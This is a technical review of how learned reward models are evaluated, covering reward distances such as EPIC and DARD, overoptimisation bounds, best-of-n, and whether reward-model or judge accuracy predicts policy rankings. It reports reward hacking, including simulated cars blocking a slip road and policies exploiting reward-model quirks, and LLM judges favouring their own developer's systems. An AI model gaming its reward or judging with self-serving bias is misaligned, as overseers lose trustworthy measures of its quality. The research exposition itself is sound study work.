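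Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC under changed dynamics in PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They computed the distances in the original maze, then trained new policies on each reward in that maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns in the table are the average total true reward per episode, not normalised.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
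|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two learned rewards with small distances from the true reward led to good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances led to poor ones. Small differences in distance are a weaker guide to policy quality. With the moved wall, the policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons did better than the one trained on the true reward, which must be due to chance or to easier training.

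Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, so under random coverage Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. Its distance from the true reward rises to 0.397 only when the coverage combines random and expert behaviour.

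EPIC did much worse in the experiments by Wulfe and colleagues. In a task that involved steering an agent among bouncing balls, a reward learned from labels produced policies at least as good as those trained on the true reward, but its EPIC distance was 0.690 under random coverage, against 0.028 for DARD. When they trained the same kind of model on shuffled transitions, including impossible ones, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which supports their explanation. However, they had chosen the model's inputs to make such failures likely. In their version of Reacher, the model had no such inputs, but EPIC under random coverage still ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. The reward with the smaller distance (0.165 against 0.182) led to a return of 33, and the other to 82.

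Wulfe and colleagues found DARD unsuitable when all transitions near a given state have almost the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because subtracting nearby rewards then leaves mostly noise. Their learned models of the dynamics usually gave distances close to those from the real dynamics, but some distances in Reacher were too low.

### When most transitions are missing

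These distances also require rewards for many transitions, but a data set may contain only a few. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid with 100 squares. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only move to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them.

One test of EPIC used eight states and rewards that differed only by random shaping. Canonicalising these rewards should give the same result every time, and with complete data it did. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

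Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds more correction terms, chosen so that most of them use only transitions that follow the dynamics behind the data. They report that it did better than EPIC and DARD when data were sparse, in tests ranging from grids to StarCraft II. The main criterion was whether rewards inferred from the same agent were closer together than rewards from different agents. This is evidence that SRRD recognises similar behaviour, which is a different task from predicting which of two policies has the higher true return.

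They also criticise STARC because computing the value of a policy can take about as much work as training one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues say their distances take little computation. Both can be right, since the calculation is exact and fast in small environments but needs a trained neural network in large ones.

### Where the true reward comes from

All of these distances require access to both rewards. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends them for offline evaluation when a data set contains the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rare outside benchmarks.

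They suggest putting the effort into one good approximation of the true reward, for example by training a model on a large set of human judgements, and comparing all other learned rewards with that. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the approximation is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the approximation, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But the 0.05 must itself be estimated, and if the human judgements missed a region like the distant spot in Mirage, the approximation could be much further from the true reward than the estimate suggests.

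## What happens when policies leave the data the reward was learned from?

A learned reward can rank two new policies in the wrong order even if its errors are small on average over the base policy's responses, because a new policy may produce mostly responses that the base policy rarely produces.

### How much the error can grow

Take the size of the error at each state-action pair and average it over the pairs the base policy visits. We can call this the training error, although real training only estimates it from a sample. Under a new policy with occupancy measure μ, the average error is

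Σ μ(s, a) · |error(s, a)| = Σ μ_base(s, a) · [μ(s, a) / μ_base(s, a)] · |error(s, a)|.

The fraction in brackets is the density ratio. If it never exceeds W, the average error under the new policy is at most W times the training error. If W is 50, a training error of 0.01 can become 0.5. This happens if the learned reward is wrong by 0.5 on 2% of the base policy's responses and right on the rest, and the new policy produces only those 2%.

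A comparison between two policies uses the difference between their occupancy measures in place of μ. Suppose the base policy in the running example is an even mixture of A and B. For any response, the probabilities under A and B then differ by at most twice the base policy's probability, so A's lead of 0.07 is safe if the training error is below 0.035. If the base policy produces the responses that distinguish A from B a tenth as often, the limit on the training error drops to 0.0035.

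Density ratios grow quickly with response length because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a new policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 145 times as likely. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the exact correction at each token into a ratio for the text so far and a ratio for the next token. Many training methods use only the next-token ratio, which leaves out the differences that built up earlier in the response.

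### How optimisation finds the errors

A policy chosen without regard to the learned reward might miss its errors by luck. A policy trained on that reward is unlikely to. The usual training objective is the learned reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives the policy that maximises it:

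new probability of a response = base probability × exp(β × learned reward) / constant.

A weaker penalty means a larger β. The density ratio is highest where the learned reward is highest, whether the response is good or its learned reward is too high.

Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the learned reward is 1 too high on 1% of them. The training error is 0.01. With β = 5, the new policy multiplies the weight of each overrated response by e⁵, or about 148, so these responses make up 60% of its output and the average error rises to 0.60. If the learned reward were 1 too low on the same 1%, the training error would also be 0.01, but the new policy would rarely produce those responses. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the ordinary regression error doesn't match the purpose of reward modelling, since the policy depends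 on the exponential of the reward.

To measure the effect on true reward, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to predict its scores. According to Mroueh, their curves show the learned reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, while the gold reward rises and then falls, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

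Later experiments have found the same failure outside language models. In a traffic simulator Laidlaw and colleagues used, a few automated cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The true reward is for a short average journey, while the training reward is for a high average speed. The two are correlated in normal driving, but the trained cars learned to block the slip road by stopping on it. Traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars behind them on the slip road waited indefinitely.

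### A guarantee based on correlation

Average speed was a reasonable reward for the way people drive. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by assuming, as Liu, Sun and Zheng do, that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the base policy. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the learned reward has a lower true return than the base policy.

Let a policy's gain be its return minus the base policy's, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of its occupancy measure from the base policy's. The theorem applies to any policy that stays within the pairs the base policy sometimes visits:

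true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward in question, measured under the base policy.

The proof adds one step to the chi-squared inequality for context shifts. If both rewards are standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then the learned reward minus r times the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the chi-squared inequality, the average of this difference under the new policy is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². That average equals the learned gain minus r times the true gain, so rearranging gives the theorem.

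For r = 0.9 and a learned gain of 0.5 standard deviations, the guarantee depends on the divergence as follows.

| χ² | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 1.32 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.62 | None |

At a divergence of 2, this bound allows the true return to be as much as 0.13 standard deviations below the base policy's. The related bound by Liu, Sun and Zheng is slightly tighter (0.23 instead of 0.21 in the first row), but both reach zero at the same divergence.

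At a given divergence, the maximum guarantee is lower for a poorly correlated reward, despite the factor 1/r. A gain in learned reward requires some divergence, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guarantee is at most √χ² times a factor that grows with r, from 0.27 at r = 0.5 to 0.63 at r = 0.9.

The theorem compares one new policy with the base policy. To compare A with B, we can apply the same argument to the difference between their occupancy measures. A ranks above B under the true reward if

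learned margin > √(1 − r²) × D,

where D² is the sum of (μA − μB)² / μ_base over all state-action pairs and the margin is in standard deviations of the learned reward. D can be small even if A and B have both moved far from the base policy, provided they moved in the same direction.

In the running example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.2, so A leads by 0.35 standard deviations. Suppose also that the base policy is again an even mixture of A and B, and that half of each policy's responses are ones the other never produces. Then D is 1.41, and the order is safe only if r is above 0.97. Even a correlation of 0.9 would not be enough to rank these two policies safely, although the base policy covers both well.

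Accurate training implies a high correlation. If the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε, according to a lemma by Laidlaw and colleagues. For example, an error of 10% of the variance gives a correlation of at least 0.9. But the undetermined constant for each prompt can ruin the correlation across prompts, so it makes sense to subtract each prompt's average from both rewards first.

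The guarantee can also be too cautious. For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but the bound is not positive for any policy. Maximising the bound will not produce a policy worse than the base policy, but it may not produce a provable improvement.

### Choosing the best of n responses

The simplest way to optimise a learned reward is to sample n responses to a prompt from the base policy and return the one with the highest learned reward. This needs no further training and makes no response more than n times as likely as under the base policy, so the learned reward's average error is at most n times its training error.

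Mroueh bounds how far this best-of-n policy can diverge from the base policy. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the chi-squared divergence at most (n − 1)² / (2n − 1), and the total variation distance at most n^(−1/(n−1)) × (1 − 1/n). All three bounds are exact when the learned reward takes a continuous range of values and never gives two responses the same score. The last two columns of the table also assume that learned rewards are normally distributed, and apply the correlation theorem with r = 0.9.

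| n | KL | χ² | Total variation | Learned gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 3.27 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 15.3 | 0.87 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | 0.92 | 2.34 | None |

The guarantee rises and then disappears, much like the gold reward in the 2022 curves, but the true gain doesn't have to follow the same pattern. If the learned reward differed from the true one only by independent normal noise, the true gain would be 0.9 times the learned gain for every n and would never fall. The true gain falls when the highest scores go mainly to overrated responses, which can happen even when the correlation is 0.9.

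Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, report that Huang and co-workers have since proved that the fall occurs for large n when the reward model has a fixed estimation error. Aminian and colleagues study a softer rule, which picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × learned reward). At β = 0 this is the base policy, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n. They find that the softer rule reduces overoptimisation, especially when the learned reward is poor.

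### Why similar actions are not enough

Developers usually penalise differences between the two policies' actions, which are easy to compute, instead of differences between their occupancy measures. For a chatbot that answers once, the choice makes no difference, because the divergence between occupancy measures equals the average divergence between responses. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this equality holds for KL divergence even if we treat every token as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

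In other tasks with many steps, however, small differences in action can accumulate into large differences in state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action distributions, from a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state, and the agent cannot return from the bad state to the good one. The learned reward rates the bad state above the good one. It is correct in two other states, where both policies behave alike, and the agent spends enough time there to produce the correlation r.

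At a discount of 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with probability 0.01 per step and the new policy with probability 0.02. The good state's share of the discounted time spent in these two states falls from 50% to 33%. With r = 0.9, the learned return rises by 0.017 standard deviations and the true return falls by the same amount. As the discount approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities shrinks towards zero but the loss does not, so any fixed penalty on actions eventually becomes too weak. The correlation theorem handles this case correctly because its penalty is at least 0.032, more than the learned gain.

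A simulated insulin pump shows the same effect. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy takes similar actions at each moment, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with penalties on actions and on occupancy measures. Occupancy measures have no simple formula in large environments, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the density ratio.

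The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. In the glucose task, the true reward is the negative of a measure of the patient's health risk, in thousands, and the training reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the learned reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

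| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Language model (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy measures | −48.9 | Same as actions |
| Chi-squared, occupancy measures | −47.6 | Same as actions |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, the true reward collapsed in both tasks. In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented the collapse but did not improve on the base policy, while penalties on occupancy measures achieved most of what training on the true reward did. Results in a pandemic simulation were similar, though further from those of training on the true reward.

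The evidence for chi-squared over KL is much weaker. In the language-model task, the two differed by 0.13, while the standard deviation between KL runs was 0.27. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the median win rate against the base policy was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. The difference in reliability was clearer. One of the five KL runs fell to 11.9%, while the worst chi-squared run reached 52.0%. In theory, chi-squared discourages extreme responses more strongly. A response that is 100 times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy adds log 100, or 4.6, to the average that defines KL, but 99 to the average that defines chi-squared.

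These figures also somewhat overstate how well each penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer could not observe the true reward to choose that strength.

### When a KL limit works

KL divergence can still support a guarantee if large errors are rare enough. For rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, Mroueh bounds the change in average reward between the base policy and a new one by √(2σ² × KL), the same limit as for context shifts. This explains the square root in the 2022 curves as an upper limit that holds for any training method.

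Applied to the learned reward, the inequality limits how much a policy can seem to improve. Mroueh's own results for the true reward are also upper limits, so they explain why the true gain is disappointing without guaranteeing that there is any. For a guarantee, we can apply the inequality to the error instead. If the error has sub-Gaussian tails with variance σ² under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ learned gain − √(2σ² × KL).

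With a learned gain of 0.5 and σ = 0.3, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.08 when the KL divergence is 1, and there is no guarantee of any gain once the divergence reaches 1.39. When comparing A and B, we subtract a penalty for each policy's divergence. If the base policy is the even mixture, both policies have a KL divergence of 0.35 from it, so A's lead of 0.07 is enough to guarantee that A is better if σ is below 0.042.

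Suppose instead that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Its variance is finite, but very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Now suppose a new policy behaves like the base policy, except that with a small probability it picks a response whose error exceeds t. If the true reward is unrelated to the error, the new policy has the same true return as the base policy.

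| Threshold t | Chance of picking such a response | Rise in learned return | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The learned return rises without bound while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so no limit on KL, however strict, prevents a useless policy from ranking first. This happens because KL penalizes a rare response only by the logarithm of its rarity. For an error of t standard deviations under a normal distribution, that logarithm grows like t²/2, which is faster than the error itself, but under the distribution above it grows only like 3 log t. The chi-squared divergence does reflect the change, and the correlation theorem still holds, though only because the variance is finite.

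A real language model has a finite vocabulary and a length limit, so it has finitely many possible responses and, as Aminian and colleagues point out, the reward has a maximum. This rules out an infinite tail in the strict sense, but it helps little if the maximum is enormous. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a KL penalty alone has not fully prevented policies from exploiting the learned reward. Heavy tails are one possible cause, but ordinary errors in a region that the penalty still permits would also be enough.

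### Moving the reward model along with the policy

All of these guarantees keep the learned reward fixed and restrict the policy. Another option is to update the reward as the policy changes. The most direct way is to have people compare the new policy's responses. The same survey describes this as a way to reduce reward hacking, but collecting new labels is slow and expensive.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels. They note that a reward model usually cannot represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited data, training therefore finds the best compromise for the base policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for the current policy's. To correct this, they multiply each labelled pair's loss by the density ratios of its two responses, so that the weighted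 average equals the expected loss on pairs from the current policy.

The correction weakens the guarantee that a given number of labels provides. Ackermann and colleagues bound the excess loss from having finitely many labels, and the bound is proportional to the largest weight, W. Part of it has the form W / √N, where N is the number of labels. If each response in a pair has a ratio of 50, the pair has a weight of 2,500, and keeping that part of the bound as small as it was with equal weights would take over six million times as many labels.

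The full weights worked well in a toy task with two-dimensional actions and a very small network as the reward model. Ordinary training soon lowered the true reward, while two reweighted reward models led to a nearly optimal policy. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues trained in rounds, with a reweighted reward model for each new round. They also measured the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous round instead of the original base policy. They used a large reward model to estimate how often the resulting policy's responses beat a reference response.

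| Task and model | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three runs, and the others are single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, three rounds raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

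The full method clearly helps, but the reweighting may contribute little. Ackermann and colleagues raised the density ratios to the power 0.001 in these experiments to keep the weights from varying too much. A pair with a ratio of 2,500 therefore has a weight of about 1.008, and nearly all pairs count the same. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Keeping the old reward model and moving only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Powers up to 0.03, which keep more of the correction, did no better than 0.001.

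A team that only wants to rank two finished policies, A and B, could also use reweighting. It would give more weight to labels on responses that A and B are likely to write, then fit the reward model once. It would need the base policy's probability for every labelled response. If A and B have moved far from the base policy, a few heavily weighted labels would determine the ranking.

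## Does accuracy on single responses predict the right order of policies?

Developers usually test a learned reward by its accuracy, which is the share of labelled pairs where the response people preferred has the higher score. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two scores, which also affects a policy's return. A reward can therefore have perfect accuracy and still rank two policies in the wrong order.

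### Every prompt right, the order wrong

Suppose there are two new policies, A and B. A's answer is truly better by 0.05 on 90% of prompts, and B's is better by 0.60 on the other 10%. A's true average margin over B is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.60 = −0.015, so B is the better policy. If the learned reward is exact on the first group but shrinks the 0.60 gap to 0.30, it still scores the better answer higher on every prompt, so its accuracy is 100%. But A's learned margin is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.30 = +0.015, which ranks A first.

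Counting wins would also put A first, by 90% to 10%, even with the true reward. This matters for leaderboards built from votes, because they count how often a system wins, not by how much.

Repeated labels can reveal the error. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose B's answer 64.6% of the time if the gap is 0.60 and 57.4% if it is 0.30. Several hundred labels on these prompts would be enough to distinguish the two gaps, but accuracy can't distinguish them because both favour the same answer.

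### Many pairs wrong, the order right

The converse also holds: because shared errors cancel out of the margin, a poor scorer can still order policies well.

Suppose policy A's answer is better than policy B's on 60% of prompts, and a judge (a language model asked to pick the better of two answers) is right 60% of the time, whichever policy wrote the better one. The judge picks A's answer on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of prompts, so A correctly ranks first. But A's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4, so establishing that lead with the same confidence takes about 25 times as many prompts.

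A second judge is right on 55% of the prompts where A's answer is better and on 90% of those where B's is. Its overall accuracy is higher, at 69%, but it picks A's answer on only 37% of prompts and so wrongly ranks B first. Using more prompts would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread across the systems, as well as on the number of errors, which is all that accuracy measures.

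According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a judge that treats all systems alike is enough to identify their ranking when answers have only two quality levels, but not when they have three or more. Suppose bad, mediocre and good answers are worth 0, 1 and 2. System X always writes mediocre answers, so it averages 1.0. System Y writes good answers 55% of the time and bad ones otherwise, so it averages 1.1. If the judge mistakes half of all mediocre answers for good ones, X's average rises to 1.5 while Y's stays at 1.1, which reverses their order.

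### How well judges rank whole systems

Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges on the responses of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each asked for a score in four ways. The study compared the judges' rankings of the systems with a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. The prompts behind those votes were similar to the 500 test prompts but not identical, so the test included a small shift in context.

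They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best judge reached 0.83, so about 8.5% of the 1,953 pairs were reversed. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, matching much larger language models. These figures are somewhat high because they use each model's best combination of question format and averaging method. Judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test on single pairs of responses, were not always better at ranking systems.

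Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a similar test on newer judges, using human votes on the same responses the judges saw. Five judges compared nine systems on 4,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with individual votes and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Of the 23 pairs of systems with a statistically clear human winner, the last column counts only those on which the judge also gave a clear verdict.

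| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed, of 36 | Clear verdicts that match the voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Haiku is one judge that agrees poorly with individual votes but ranks systems well. Before running the study, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Judges with higher kappa also had higher tau, though this comparison covers only five judges and nine systems. With so few systems, Han and Kim could not tell from tau alone whether a judge's errors were systematic or random.

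With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the voters' winner on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas eight pairs needed samples of 50 or more human votes. Opus failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Random errors would mostly have averaged out, so these two judges probably had consistent preferences that the voters did not share. For example, Opus favoured systems from its own developer more than the voters did, and Luna strongly favoured systems from Anthropic, a competitor.

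Asking a second judge is a common safeguard, but it helped only against Luna's errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Haiku and Luna reached the same clear verdict on only eight pairs, and seven of those verdicts were right. A team without human votes would not know which of these situations it was in.

The overall pattern changed little with prompt language. Tau ranged from 0.11 to 0.94 on English prompts and from 0.17 to 0.89 on others. The type of task may matter more. In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that the rank correlation between judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or lower, and that changing the judge often reordered the models.

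Votes are an imperfect reference too. When the three cheaper judges (Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna) all picked a winner, they all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of prompts. If their disagreements had been independent, that figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but the voter may also have chosen the worse answer. Removing a few votes can also change some leaderboards.

### Choosing a reward to train on

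Developers also use accuracy to decide which reward model to train a policy on. The question then is whether training on the most accurate reward model produces the best policy.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used another reward model in place of the true reward. For each language model, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the resulting gains in true reward. The correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 or stronger in either direction would occur about one time in six even if accuracy and gain were unrelated.

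In the main experiment, Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training prompts, so a change of prompts can't explain the weak correlation. They found similar results on a second set of prompts, with a different stand-in for the true reward, and with a GPT model judging the final policies.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting policy, Qwen3-8B, with each of two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them). The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, coding and conversation, but the results of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

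They suggest that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as the response's use of bullet points, and that the policy learned to exploit this. They therefore propose a stricter score, which counts a choice as correct only if the stated reason also matches a reference. Across the policies they trained, accuracy correlated with final performance at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

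However, these figures come from only about seven policies, and the collapsed one strongly influences them. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. So accuracy worked fairly well except for one reward model, though a developer would not have known in advance which one.

The choice of test questions also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the final policies' performance (a correlation below 0.32). Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60% (a correlation above 0.77), most likely because CARE's questions are closer to the tasks used for the final evaluation.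 *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark predicts policy quality better than others do. These comparisons all favour the measure that the same paper introduces, so independent tests would be more convincing.

A reward model's specific weaknesses can affect the resulting policy more than its average accuracy does. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores on a chat benchmark mainly by making answers longer, whereas training with a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable. The paper concludes that higher accuracy on RewardBench does not necessarily lead to a better policy.

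Accuracy may be a better guide when the policy changes less. Lai and colleagues cite a finding from RewardBench 2 that scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results but often failed to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n does. But in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy may not match best-of-n performance on reasoning tasks either.

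### Errors that don't hurt training, and errors that help

Shang and colleagues explain part of the weak correlation by asking how each error affects training. A policy turns a number for each response, called a logit, into a probability. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the logit at a rate of

probability of the response × (its learned reward − the policy's average learned reward).

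A response that scores below the average therefore loses probability, whether its score is slightly or far too low. Errors among such responses are usually harmless, unless one of them is actually the best response. Errors on very rare responses are also harmless at first, because their effect is multiplied by the response's tiny probability. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the learned and the true reward then gives policies that stay within a chosen total variation distance of each other. But the limit on how probable the wrongly scored responses can be shrinks exponentially with training time. Overrated responses can therefore eventually dominate, even if they start out rare.

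Some errors speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and all others have a reward of −1. The average true reward is −0.44.

| Response | Rate with the true reward | Rate if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 | 0.30 × (−0.02) = −0.006 |

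With the true reward, the mediocre response's logit grows 26 times as fast as the best response's. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost all the time, and learning nearly stops because the best response has become so rare. A reward that underrates the mediocre response avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

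The same error would badly distort a ranking of finished policies. A policy that always gives the mediocre response has a true return of 0.8. One that gives the best response 5% of the time and a bad one otherwise has a true return of −0.9. The learned reward scores them −1 and −0.9, so it ranks the much worse policy first. A reward that is good for training can be bad for comparing the resulting policies, and vice versa.

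Overrating a bad response is harmful even if the best response still scores highest, because a common bad response with a middling score can slow training.

Based on this analysis, Shang and colleagues define a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the rejected response scores below the starting policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less true reward. Giving more weight to pairs of likely responses did not help consistently. Even the improved measures had correlations below 0.4 with the gain in true reward. The analysis assumes a single prompt and exact knowledge of how each change affects the average reward, so it leaves out much of what happens in real training.

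### New wording and new subjects

A reward model's accuracy also changes when the responses differ from those in its training data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two types of reward model. An explicit reward model adds an output layer to a language model and calculates the score from the model's internal representation of the response. An implicit one has no such layer, and its score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model.

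They built both types from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained both types on the same data. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
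| Maths | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

For the chat models, "new wording" means responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and "new subject" means maths and code. For the maths models, "new wording" means a different set of maths responses, and "new subject" means chat and code. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Neither type is more robust in general. After training on chat, the explicit models were better with new wording and the implicit ones with new subjects. After training on maths, the implicit models did no better than chance on maths responses from another source, while the explicit models were almost perfect on these. Neither type had learned anything useful about chat or code.

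In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to score responses that agree with a statement above responses that disagree. Both types reached 100% accuracy on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%. If one policy always agreed and another always disagreed, and both used the new wording, the implicit reward would almost always rank them in the wrong order.

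According to the paper's analysis, this happens because an implicit model learns by making particular words more likely. Raising the probability of one word takes probability away from alternatives, including synonyms, so a paraphrase of a good response can lose reward during training.

Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs but did not rank policies. A fall in accuracy from 75% to 67% would be most likely to make a ranking wrong if only one of the policies used the unfamiliar wording.

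### Calibration on the policy's own responses

For tasks with right and wrong answers, calibration is a more direct check than accuracy. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. If this holds for every score on each policy's own answers, each policy's average score equals its share of correct answers, so the policies are ranked correctly.

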